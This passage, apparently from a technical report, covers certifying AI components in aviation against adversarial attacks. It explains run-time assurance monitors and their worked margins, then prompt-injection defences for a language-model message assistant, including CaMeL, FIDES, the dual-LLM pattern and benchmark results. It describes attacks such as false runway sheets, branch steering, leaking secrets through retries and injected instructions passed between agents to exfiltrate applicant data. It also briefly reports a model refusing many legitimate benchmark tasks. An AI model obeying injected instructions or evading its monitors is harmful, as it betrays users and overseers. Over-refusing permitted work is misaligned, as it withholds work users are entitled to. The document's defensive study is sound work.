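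Article 15 will mostly apply to aircraft makers indirectly. Article 108 amended the EU's basic aviation law to require the EU to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first attempt to do so.

For other products, the high-risk requirements in the Act as adopted in 2024 were to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need a safety assessment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers should therefore check the amended text before relying on the original dates.

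### The draft standard prEN 18282

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard to support Article 15(5). They sent the draft, prEN 18282, to their members for comment in May 2026, and a standards catalogue lists its publication date as January 2027. If the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, providers who follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

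CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* states that no one can eliminate all AI-specific security risks. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider may use alternative measures but must justify them in the technical documentation. This is close to a provision for weaknesses that cannot be removed.

The draft sorts measures by the Act's five verbs and applies them in turn to each main type of attack. CEN-CENELEC define *detect* as identifying an attack or an attempt, and *control* as limiting, containing or managing its consequences over time. For the landing aid, the sequence might look like this:

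| Step | Possible measure for the landing aid |
| --- | --- |
| Prevent | Train on adversarial examples and inspect the ground near the runway |
| Detect | Compare the camera position with the radio position |
| Respond | Abandon the approach |
| Resolve | Remove the sheet and investigate how it worked |
| Control | Never let the camera position alone steer the aircraft near the ground |

Only the first of these, prevention, applies to the network itself, and engineers know it is incomplete. A provider could accept weak prevention and put most of its effort into the other four. The draft also has a clause on accepting the remaining risk and others on adversarial testing, including what testers should assume the attacker knows.

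The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a *small* change from a typical one, so a large printed sheet may not qualify. The sheet falls under the broader term "model evasion", which covers any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. For the message assistant, the relevant term is *indirect prompt injection*.

### Vehicles and medical devices

Carmakers in Europe and many other countries need approval under UN Regulation No. 155, which has covered all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024. The manufacturer must run an audited process for managing cyber risks, assess the risks to each vehicle type, apply proportionate mitigations and test them. The authority approves the vehicle type, not the resistance of a particular AI model, so a manufacturer may protect a weak component with other parts of the car. The regulation has the same gap as its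 aviation counterpart, because it defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, which does not clearly cover physical changes to the car's surroundings, such as a sticker on a stop sign.

In the United States, the law requires makers of connected medical devices to provide reasonable assurance that the device *and related systems* are secure, and to have a plan to handle vulnerabilities found later. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells manufacturers to assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness instead of estimating a probability from past events. This is consistent with the argument against using attack rates in a fault tree. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists model evasion among the threats to address.

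Medical regulators weigh a device's risks against its benefits to patients, so they may accept a scanner with a known weakness if it finds cancers that doctors would otherwise miss. Aircraft certifiers largely lack this option, so an aircraft maker cannot normally offset an unsafe feature by showing that the landing aid is useful.

### Where each rule places the burden

The table shows the position in late 2026.

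| Rule | Status | Demand on the model | Who or what must deal with a successful attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Adversarial testing; nothing at level A or B | The system, by failing safely and securely |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; EASA's responses to comments outstanding in September | General trustworthiness specifications | Probably left to means of compliance and later rules |
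| Proposed Issue 03 | Draft; consultation closed in August | Guidance extended to more techniques | The system, perhaps with no person present |
| ED-324 / ARP6983, first edition | Draft; target end of 2026 | Sound training and performance, up to level C | Outside its scope; left to the security standards |
| FAA roadmap and issue papers | Strategy, with case-by-case agreements | Agreed for each project | Agreed for each project |
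| Overarching properties | Research, not FAA policy | Correct behaviour in foreseeable conditions | The network's software or the equipment that receives its output |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but indirect for aviation | No separate robustness threshold | The AI system, as the provider defines it |
| prEN 18282 | Draft | Preventive measures, or justified alternatives | The system, through the other four steps |
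| UN Regulation No. 155 | In force | None specific to AI | The vehicle and the manufacturer's processes |
| US medical-device law | In force | Evasion named in draft FDA guidance | The device and related systems |

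## Limiting what a component can do to the aircraft

Most of these rules leave the rest of the system to deal with an attack that gets past the model. One way is *containment*, which limits the effects a component can have, whatever it outputs. For example, a speed limiter on a lorry caps its speed however hard the driver presses the pedal, even if the driver is drunk.

The benefit of containment depends on how the aircraft moves and on a few simple parts that the attacker cannot reach, whereas the benefit of other protective measures depends on what the attacker tries next. A detector looks for signs of an attack, such as an image with odd statistics, and helps only if it recognises them. Redundancy adds more components that do the same job, but one printed sheet may mislead them all. Better training makes attacks succeed less often. An applicant should probably use all three alongside containment.

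The US Air Force already flies a system of this kind on its F-16s, with the pilot as the untrusted component. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes one rescue. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g and over 400 knots. The aircraft dropped from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It used no information about why the aircraft was diving, so it would have reacted the same way to a dive commanded by a manipulated neural network.

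### Simplex and the run-time assurance standard

In the *Simplex architecture*, a simple, well-verified controller protects a system that normally runs on a complicated, high-performance one. Lui Sha and colleagues proposed the design in 1998, and Sha developed it in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

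Sha illustrates the idea with a sorting program. A complicated routine sorts a list, and a short program checks the result. If the result is wrong, a slow but verified routine sorts the list again. The final list is correct regardless of what did the first sort. Sha also examined whether it helps to divide the effort among several different versions of a program. According to Foo's slides on Sha's paper, the answer depends on the architecture, and a simple, reliable core matters more than the amount of diversity.

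An aircraft is harder to protect than a list because a bad landing can't be corrected afterwards. The protection has to act before harm occurs, so it has to predict where the aircraft could go.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269, turns the idea into an industry standard. It calls the approach *run-time assurance*, because the evidence of safety comes partly from checks during flight. The untrusted component, which ASTM calls the complex function, works alongside four assured parts:

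- An input manager checks incoming data before the other assured parts use it.
- A monitor watches the component's output, the aircraft's behaviour or both.
- A switch passes on the output of either the component or the fallback, never both.
- A fallback, which ASTM calls a recovery function, keeps the aircraft safe after a handover.

The designer sets two boundaries. Crossing the inner one triggers the fallback, and crossing the outer one means the protection has failed. The space between them must be large enough for the whole recovery, from the first sensor reading to the end of the manoeuvre. ASTM requires the designer to quantify every delay in that process.

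The designer also has to work out where the protection applies:

coverage = (conditions the monitors can judge) ∩ (conditions the fallbacks can handle)

The aircraft may use the component only in conditions where both the monitor and the fallback work. If the monitor works in all weather but the fallback works only in light winds, the aircraft may use the component only in light winds. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include members of the working group that revised the standard, explain in *ASTM F3269* that the designer must cover any other conditions with a new monitor or fallback, or forbid operation in them.

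The standard is a limited basis for approving an airliner, because ASTM wrote it for unmanned aircraft and says only that it may suit some aspects of crewed ones. ASTM also warns designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for good component design, so an applicant could not cite the standard to justify putting a carelessly trained network behind a monitor.

### The handover rule

The monitor has to keep the aircraft within a smaller set of states than its limits allow, because an aircraft can still be within its limits even when nothing can stop it from exceeding them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time.

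Call this smaller set R. It contains every state, meaning every combination of position, speed, attitude and so on, from which the fallback can keep the aircraft safe from then on. The monitor hands over whenever

Reach(s, any output, T) ⊄ R

Here s is the aircraft's current state, and Reach is the set of all states the aircraft could enter within the next T seconds, across all outputs the component can produce. The symbol ⊄ means "does not lie entirely inside". The fallback therefore takes over as soon as some possible output could carry the aircraft out of R before the fallback can act.

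*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming framework for robots and proves that this works. The framework's monitor runs every Δ seconds and looks 2Δ ahead. If a check finds that no output could take the robot out of R within 2Δ, the robot is certain to be inside R at the next check, Δ seconds later. If that next check fails, the robot still cannot leave R for another Δ seconds, and the fallback is certain to run at least once in that time. The fallback then keeps the robot inside R, because R contains only states from which it can do so. The same reasoning applies at every later check, so the robot never leaves R.

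The proof assumes nothing about how the untrusted controller works. The rule covers every possible output, so the margin can be set without estimating how skilled attackers are, how often they attack or how likely they are to succeed.

Something must enforce the list of possible outputs. Desai and colleagues point out that their guarantee holds only while the controller's outputs belong to the assumed set. If engineers calculate the margin assuming the component can command only a gentle descent, but it can command a steep one, the margin is wrong. The safest arrangement is an assured limiter outside the component that reduces any command above the permitted maximum to that maximum.

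Another version of Simplex checks only the output the component has actually requested. In *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), the monitor predicts the state one time step ahead and passes the request on if that state is still in the safe set. This needs no estimate of the attacker either, and it lets the aircraft fly closer to the boundary because harmless requests go through. However, the monitor must intercept every request and predict its effect before passing it on. The landing aid sends positions, which an autopilot turns into commands, so predicting the effect of a single output would also require a model of the autopilot. Checking all possible outputs may be easier to justify to an authority, since the monitor then needs only the aircraft's state and the limits on what the autopilot can do.

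### A height margin worked out

Suppose an untrusted component guides an aircraft that must stay above a minimum height. The aircraft is descending at 5 m/s, and a limiter lets the component add at most 2 m/s² of downward acceleration. The fallback needs 0.5 seconds to take effect, including the wait for the next check, and can then accelerate the aircraft upwards at 3 m/s².

In the worst case, the component pushes down as hard as it can throughout the delay. The aircraft loses

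5 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 2.75 m

and is then descending at 5 + 2 × 0.5 = 6 m/s. To stop the descent, the fallback needs another

6² / (2 × 3) = 6 m.

The monitor must therefore hand over no lower than 8.75 m above the minimum height. With v for the rate of descent, a for the component's worst acceleration, τ for the delay and b for the fallback's acceleration, the general formula is

margin = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)² / (2b)

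The table shows what happens if one value changes and the others stay the same.

| Case | Margin |
| --- | --- |
| As above | 8.75 m |
| The component can add 4 m/s² instead of 2 | 11.17 m |
| The delay is 1 second instead of 0.5 | 14.17 m |
| The fallback manages 1.5 m/s² instead of 3 | 14.75 m |
| The aircraft descends at 10 m/s instead of 5 | 25.42 m |

Doubling the component's power to do harm adds less than 2.5 m to the margin, because the component has only half a second to act, whereas doubling the rate of descent almost triples the margin. A designer who needs a smaller margin would do better to slow the descent or speed up the handover than to argue about how much harm an attacker could make the component do.

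A real calculation would also have to account for the time an aircraft takes to pitch up, downdraughts that can use up some of the fallback's acceleration, and instrument errors. If the altimeter can read 1 m too high, the monitor has to hand over at a reading of 9.75 m. Engineers can measure and bound all of these with ordinary methods, provided the attacker cannot influence them.

### Keeping the component away from its monitor

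Containment fails if the component can interfere with the monitor directly. On many modern airliners, several functions share one computer to save weight and power. *Partitioning* keeps them from interfering with each other. The hardware gives each program its own region of memory and blocks writes elsewhere. The operating system gives each program fixed time slots and stops it when its slot ends. If the monitor has 10 milliseconds out of every 50, it still gets them if the neural network crashes or gets stuck in a loop.

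ASTM recommends partitioning but gives no method. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, requires software that enforces a partition to have an assurance level at least as high as that of the most critical program it separates. A level A monitor that shares a computer with the network therefore needs a level A operating system.

Neural networks make partitioning harder because they move a lot of data. The cores of a multicore processor often share a memory channel, so a network on one core can slow down a monitor on another without writing to the monitor's memory. The applicant has to measure and bound this interference, or put the monitor on a separate computer, which adds weight but makes isolation much easier to show. Partitioning also does not stop the network from sending a false runway position through its permitted channel, because the channel is meant to carry positions.

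### Lower assurance levels for the contained part

If the authority allows a lower assurance level for the untrusted component because independent equipment can prevent the accident, that equipment must meet the original level. For run-time assurance, Nagarajan and colleagues state that if the function needs level A, the parts that bound it do too.

The usual allocation rules come from ARP4754A, an SAE guideline for developing aircraft systems. They apply when an accident would require errors in two or more independent parts.

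| Worst effect if all the parts fail | One strong part | Two medium parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | One part at A, the others at C or higher | Two parts at B, the others at C or higher |
| Hazardous | One part at B, the others at D or higher | Two parts at C, the others at D or higher |

The lower levels are minimums. If a part can cause a hazardous effect by itself before anything else can intervene, it needs level B even if the table allows a lower level. The parts must also be independent in what they do and how they were developed, so no single mistake in a requirement or design can make them all fail.

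For a landing aid whose undetected error would be catastrophic, the only realistic option is for the applicant to develop the monitor, switch and fallback to level A and the network to level C. The other option would probably require the network to reach level B, which EASA does not currently accept for machine learning. Even the first option depends on EASA interpreting its guidance to allow a lower level for the network based on equipment outside the AI constituent.

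There is some tension between these rules and the run-time assurance standard. ASTM describes the component as "unassured", which suggests that it needs no particular level, while the allocation rules still demand level C if the joint failure would be catastrophic. Level C is not easy for a neural network. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel examined the problem in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* with a network that finds and classifies airport signs in camera images. The level it needs depends on its use:

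- If the system only reads signs aloud to the pilot, level D is enough.
- If it warns the crew of a "do not enter" sign and then brakes the aircraft, it needs level C.
- If it steers an aircraft with no pilot, it needs level B or A.

The team trained the network mainly on images from a flight simulator and reached an average precision above 99% on a test set that also included real photographs. They concluded that existing standards could be met at level D. At level C and above, they found several objectives problematic, including the requirement to show that tests have exercised the structure of the code. One remedy they were evaluating was to combine dissimilar components, which would lower the requirement from C to D. Containment might therefore lower the landing aid's required level from C, which nobody can reach, to D, which is still difficult.

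### A monitor that uses machine learning

Simple monitors tend to be cautious because they have little information. A monitor that measures only the distance to nearby objects may brake a car for a vehicle parked safely in the next lane. A neural network could supply the lane positions, but designers normally keep information they can't verify out of the safety equipment.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, May 2026) relaxes this restriction under stated conditions. Its monitor uses a laser scanner and a geometric method guaranteed to find any obstacle tall enough for its distance, and it brakes if the neural network misses one. The paper uses this guarantee to calculate a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time.

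The new design lets information flow both ways. When the network proposes an unsafe action, the monitor can send back the constraint that the action violates and let the driving software plan again. The monitor then checks the new plan and brakes if that plan is also unsafe. Sending information back in this way raises few concerns, because no plan is carried out without passing the check.

Sending machine-learning outputs to the monitor is riskier than sending data the other way. The monitor may use such an output only if it is independent of the function being monitored, meaning that neither feeds into the other. A monitor that checks obstacle detection can therefore use lane detection, but not an output that feeds into obstacle detection, because one fault could then cause errors in both the detector and its monitor. Bansal and colleagues defer outputs that depend on obstacle detection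 to later work.

They tested the design in a driving simulator by making the network miss a stationary obstacle, with ten runs for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Network with the older monitor | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Network with a monitor that uses lane detection | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

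No car hit the obstacle in the next lane, but with the older monitor, nearly every car made an emergency stop for it, which ended the run. The monitor that used lane information usually just released the throttle. In a separate test of replanning in another simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 runs. The two halves of the design have not yet run together in one vehicle, and ten runs per case is a small sample.

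The benefit is real, but the independence condition suits ordinary faults better than attacks. Two outputs count as independent if neither feeds into the other, even if both come from the same sensors. In the simulator, one large network produced both the lanes and the obstacles. An attacker who changed the scene might corrupt both at once, for example by painting a false lane line that makes an obstacle ahead appear to be in the next lane. The monitor would then release the throttle when it should brake.

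The paper's own formulas show how much this could matter. Suppose lane detection and obstacle detection are both wrong. Let f₁ be the chance that the lane error alone leads to a dangerous action, f₂ the chance that the missed obstacle does so if nothing intervenes, and f₃ the chance that the lane error misleads the monitor. The chance of a dangerous action is then

- f₁ with the older monitor,
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with the monitor that uses lane detection, and
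- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no monitor.

With illustrative values of 0.1 for f₁ and 0.9 for both f₂ and f₃, these come to 10%, 83% and 91%. The new monitor would be only slightly better than none against an attack that corrupts both outputs. Bansal and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover this case, and they also assume that no sensor fails or sends corrupted signals. If a component has a weakness that cannot be removed, a certifier should assume that one attack can corrupt every learned output based on the same scene. The monitor could still use learned information if it only made the monitor more cautious, because a false lane line could then cause an unnecessary stop but not prevent a necessary one.

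### What the landing aid's monitor can see

The same problem arises in a simpler form if the landing aid's monitor uses the aid's own camera. The monitor needs to know where the aircraft is relative to the runway, and a printed sheet that misleads the network may mislead the monitor too. A second camera beside the first would see the same sheet. The proof by Desai and colleagues assumes trustworthy estimates of the robot's state, so it doesn't apply if an attacker can falsify what the monitor measures.

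The data checks in ASTM's standard would not reliably catch a false runway position. They include tests for values outside a plausible range, corrupted messages and disagreement between independent measurements. A false position can easily pass the first two. Comparing the camera with the aircraft's motion sensors is better, but if that check tolerated a mismatch of 0.5 m/s, an attacker could shift the apparent runway sideways at 0.4 m/s for 40 seconds and move it 16 m without triggering an alarm. An error that stayed constant from the moment the runway came into view would cause no mismatch in speed.

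The monitor therefore needs an independent position source, such as a radio landing system or satellite navigation combined with a runway database. That source needs protection too, because an attacker who also falsified it could make its error match the AI component's.

The fallback needs trustworthy information too. A go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the approach and climbs away, is the obvious choice because it does not require the exact position of the runway, but it still requires airspeed, attitude, height, engine power and a climb path clear of terrain. A fallback that completes the landing also needs its own precise position source. In Airbus's demonstration flights of a vision-based take-off and landing system, a radio landing system was available as a backup and safety pilots were on board, according to Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues in *Classification for Avionics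 Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*. Those arrangements are sensible for a trial, but a camera-based aid would be most useful at airports that have no radio landing system, which is also where containment is hardest to provide.

Schweiger and colleagues also report that certified backup controllers can supervise a learned component only where a traditional algorithm exists for the problem and can reliably check the component's behaviour. For collision avoidance, a stored table can even supply the right answers. No traditional algorithm recognises runways in images well enough, so the landing aid's monitor has to check the resulting flight path instead.

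### Room to land

A minimum height works well except during landing. At a normal descent rate of 3.5 m/s, with the other values from the worked example unchanged, the margin is about 5.4 m. A monitor that never allowed contact with the ground would take control at that height above every runway and climb away.

To permit landings, the monitor must let the aircraft touch the runway but not the ground beside it, so it needs an accurate estimate of the aircraft's position. Suppose the runway is 45 m wide and the aircraft's wheels span 10 m. The centre of the aircraft can then be at most 17.5 m from the centreline. If the recovery needs 5 m of sideways room, 12.5 m remain for errors in the position estimate and normal movement under the component's control.

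| Largest error in the monitor's position | Room left for the component |
| --- | --- |
| 1 m | 11.5 m |
| 10 m | 2.5 m |
| 15 m | None |

If the monitor's position source had a 10 m error, an ordinary gust could trigger a go-around, and with a 15 m error the monitor could never let the component land the aircraft. A 1 m error would leave ample margin, but the autopilot could then land using that same source, and the applicant would have to explain what the camera adds. The camera might provide a useful check on the radio signal or allow smoother guidance, but these are smaller benefits than landing where no other guidance exists.

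A narrower function avoids much of this difficulty. The landing aid could guide the aircraft down to 60 m above the ground and then hand control to a pilot who can see the runway, if the authority accepts a pilot in that role. At a descent rate of 3.5 m/s, the monitor would trigger the fallback at about 65 m unless the pilot had already taken control. The margin is small compared with the height available, and the monitor needs a reliable height and a map of the terrain instead of a position accurate to a metre. The aid would still reduce the crew's work during the approach, but it would no longer land the aircraft.

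### An attacker who forces handovers

Even if containment works perfectly, an attacker can still trigger the monitor. A sheet the attacker places beside the runway may make every arriving aircraft go around, even though it cannot cause a crash. The fallback then has to work far more often than the designers would expect from ordinary errors.

Suppose a runway has 100 landings a day, the network makes a serious error on one landing in 10,000, and the fallback fails once in 10 million uses. Ordinary errors trigger the fallback once every 100 days, so it fails at that runway about once in 2.7 million years. If an adversarial sheet causes a handover on every landing, the expected interval between failures falls to about 270 years. No sheet would stay in place that long, but while it is there, the risk from a failed fallback is 10,000 times higher. The fallback's reliability must therefore be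 acceptable even if every landing uses it.

Desai and colleagues designed their system to return control to the component once the robot is well inside the safe region, and *SOTER on ROS* (2020) explains that this keeps the loss of performance small. They also prove that the component then keeps control for a minimum time, which prevents rapid switching after an ordinary fault. But if an attack continues, the component will push the robot towards the boundary again, and the cycle will repeat. The robot will remain safe but may never finish its task, and an aircraft in the same cycle would also be burning fuel.

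ASTM tells designers to prevent frequent switching but doesn't prescribe a method. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish *unlatched* systems, which return control as soon as the aircraft is back in the safe set, from *latched* ones, which wait for a specified release condition. The landing aid should be latched. After one handover, it could stay off for the rest of the approach, and the airline could keep it off for that runway until someone has inspected the ground. An attacker could then force only one go-around per aircraft, and only until the first reports reached other crews. The drawback is that a single false alarm would also disable the aid, so false alarms must be rare.

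Latching does not help aircraft already on their way. If ten crews arrive within an hour and all have to go around, controllers must fit ten extra approaches into the traffic, and some aircraft may have little fuel to spare. The applicant should therefore assign a severity to the handover itself and assume that an attacker can cause it at will. This is another reason to hand over early, because a go-around from 65 m is closer to routine than a sudden climb from a few metres above the runway, particularly if the crew has another runway or another way to find this one.

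## Limiting what a language-model component can do

A physical limit works for the landing aid because its errors cause harm only through the aircraft's movement, which a monitor can measure. The message assistant could also do harm by forwarding a confidential airline message, changing a flight plan on a stranger's behalf, or telling the crew that a closed taxiway is open. A terrain monitor would still catch a descent towards the hills, but altitude and speed readings can't be used to tell whether a summary is true. Containing a language model therefore requires permissions that limit which tools it can use and whose text can influence that use.

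### Confused deputies and least privilege

The original confused deputy, which Norm Hardy described in 1988, was a compiler. It had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user without that permission told it to save output to the billing file in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

Any language model that has tools and reads outside text can become such a deputy. David C advises designers to plan for the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. He also recommends that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, an airport employee who writes notices cannot reply to a clearance, so the assistant should not be able to reply to one while it is influenced by that employee's notice.

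The rule is a form of *least privilege*, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces most current designs to security ideas from the 1970s. One of these is the *reference monitor*, a tamper-proof program that checks every action and is small enough to verify. It checks permissions in the way that the landing aid's monitor checks positions.

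### Tracking where information came from

Software can reduce privileges only if it tracks whose text influenced a decision. *Information-flow tracking* labels each piece of data and passes the labels on to everything derived from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and combined data is untrusted if any part of it is. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one message, and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

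FIDES can then require that a consequential action goes ahead only if

ℓ(choice of tool) ⊔ ℓ(argument 1) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(argument n) = trusted

Here ℓ is the integrity label of each item and ⊔ combines labels, so one untrusted item blocks the action. A looser policy could require a trusted recipient but allow the message body to come from the web.

Nobody can tell exactly which inputs shaped a model's answer, so the answer takes on the labels of all of them. In a simple agent, one airport notice would make every later decision untrusted and block every later action. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables that the planning model can pass on without reading.

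FIDES's guarantee assumes that the user's messages and the agent's configuration are trustworthy and that the attacker can tamper only with outside data. FIDES can stop secret data from being copied to the wrong reader, but someone who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer part of a secret. Costa and colleagues deliberately accept this gap.

### A model that plans and a model that reads

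*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. The *privileged* model reads the user's request, plans the actions and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. The *quarantined* model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program passes data between them.

Suppose a user wants to write to a customer whose address is in a long email. The privileged model calls the quarantined model to find the address. The ordinary program stores the answer as $VAR$ and passes only the name $VAR$ to the privileged model. The privileged model then outputs an instruction to send a message to $VAR$, and the program fills in the address when it sends the message.

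An attacker who controls the email but not the user's request or the program cannot make the privileged model choose a different action, because that model never reads the email. The attacker can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, and the agent would then send the intended kind of message to someone the user did not choose.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds information-flow tracking to deal with the wrong address. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

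1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs something from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model like a function.
3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the call and the records attached to its arguments, and allows or refuses it.

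In one published example, a program reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's email address from it, and sends the time of a meeting to that address. An attacker who posts in the channel can substitute another address. A policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the message even when the address really is Bob's.

The main guarantee is *control-flow integrity*. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define it as confining the agent to a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can influence which branch of the plan the agent takes, but cannot add a new one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls the abuse of this influence *branch steering*. For example, if the plan is to request another runway whenever a notice reports a closure, a false notice can trigger the request.

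How much protection the guarantee gives depends on the plan. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) switched off CaMeL's policies and asked it to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so an attacker who wrote the file could choose any tool and do almost anything without making the agent depart from its plan.

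CaMeL's label tracking also has gaps. Suppose a program starts with the trusted value "runway open" and changes it to "closed" only if the quarantined model finds a closure in the notices. If an attacker's text hides the closure, the program skips the change and the value keeps its trusted label, even though the attacker determined it. Garby and colleagues demonstrated the same flaw with a secret bank balance. They also found that CaMeL retries failed programs in an outer loop that it does not track, so an attacker could learn a secret one bit at a time by seeing whether each attempt was blocked.

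Their own system closes these leaks. A proof verified by the Lean proof checker shows that untrusted input cannot change the probabilities of trusted results, except by preventing the program from finishing. The proof covers every program in their language without an *endorsement*, an explicit instruction to treat some untrusted data as trusted. It assumes developers have labelled the data sources correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool.

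### Several agents and several requests

A group of agents can still be insecure when each agent is secured individually. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents and asked them to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An instruction hidden in the applicant database did not affect the agent that read the database. But the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

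An aircraft could have the same problem if the airline used a language model on the ground to summarise airport notices and sent the summary to the cockpit as an airline message. The untrusted text would arrive under the airline's name. Labels also have to be kept from one request to the next, as *SPA* (2026) argues for assistants with a memory. If the message assistant saves a weather summary for later in the flight, it has to save the label too.

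### Simpler patterns

Many applications do not need a program written for each request. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six patterns, including the two-model design and CaMeL's approach of writing a program. All six restrict an agent so that it can no longer perform arbitrary tasks. The other four are:

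| Pattern | Restriction | What an attacker can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Influence the choice, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside data | Change the content of a planned action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate, isolated model call processes each document, and only a restricted result goes forward | Falsify the result for the attacker's own document |
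| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's wording before the model writes its answer | Influence the step that came before the deletion |

Map-reduce suits airport notices well because each notice gets its own model call and ordinary code assembles the results, so a poisoned notice can affect only its own result. If one call read all the notices together, a poisoned notice could make the model leave out another notice about a closed runway.

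A cruder approach is to forbid dangerous combinations of abilities. Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can access private data, read untrusted content and communicate externally, as McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, explains. Such an agent can be tricked into sending the data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond data theft. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

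- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should have human approval or another reliable check. The rule is easy to audit, but it guarantees less than CaMeL does. It stops an injected instruction from leading to a serious action, provided the missing property really is absent. Human approval fails as a protection if the person approves actions without looking, as Meta acknowledges. The message assistant reads outside text and has access to sensitive systems, so under this rule it could not send anything without a pilot's approval.

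### Tasks completed with and without protection

Most evaluations use *AgentDojo*, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent does office work with simulated tools while attackers plant instructions in the data. It has 97 tasks in four areas (general office work, Slack, banking and travel) and 35 attacker goals. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in its original evaluation, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens.

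Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted the benchmark for groups of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model in each arrangement. They switched off CaMeL's policies, so the table shows only the effect of separating instructions from data. The task figures come from runs without attacks.

| Model | Tasks completed, no protection | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Successful attacks, no protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
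| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |

The task figures for Fable 5 exclude the tasks it refused. It refused often, perhaps because the benchmark looks like an attack. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL with any model. With CaMeL in each agent, up to 0.5% of attacks succeeded, all by passing from one agent to another.

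Limiting what GPT-5.5 could do lowered its task completion by about 21 percentage points, even though none of the benchmark's attacks had succeeded against it without the limits. Those attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero success rate may reflect the benchmark more than the model. The limits give an applicant an argument that still holds when someone invents a better attack.

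Switching on CaMeL's policies reduces task completion further. In the banking part of AgentDojo, Garby and colleagues ran 16 tasks three times each with GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs with its policies off and 18 with them on. The policies blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but only one of 240 attacks had succeeded without them. Garby and colleagues' own agent completed 36 of 48 runs with its checks always on, partly because it is allowed to endorse data before it has read anything untrusted. When the agent used a different model, removing endorsement lowered its score from 36 to 30.

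Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on that agent succeeded. In both cases the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced its contents. No label can prevent this, because the user chose to let the file determine the payment. Garby and colleagues report that three other systems failed on similar cases or excluded them, and call this the semantic limit of information-flow defences.

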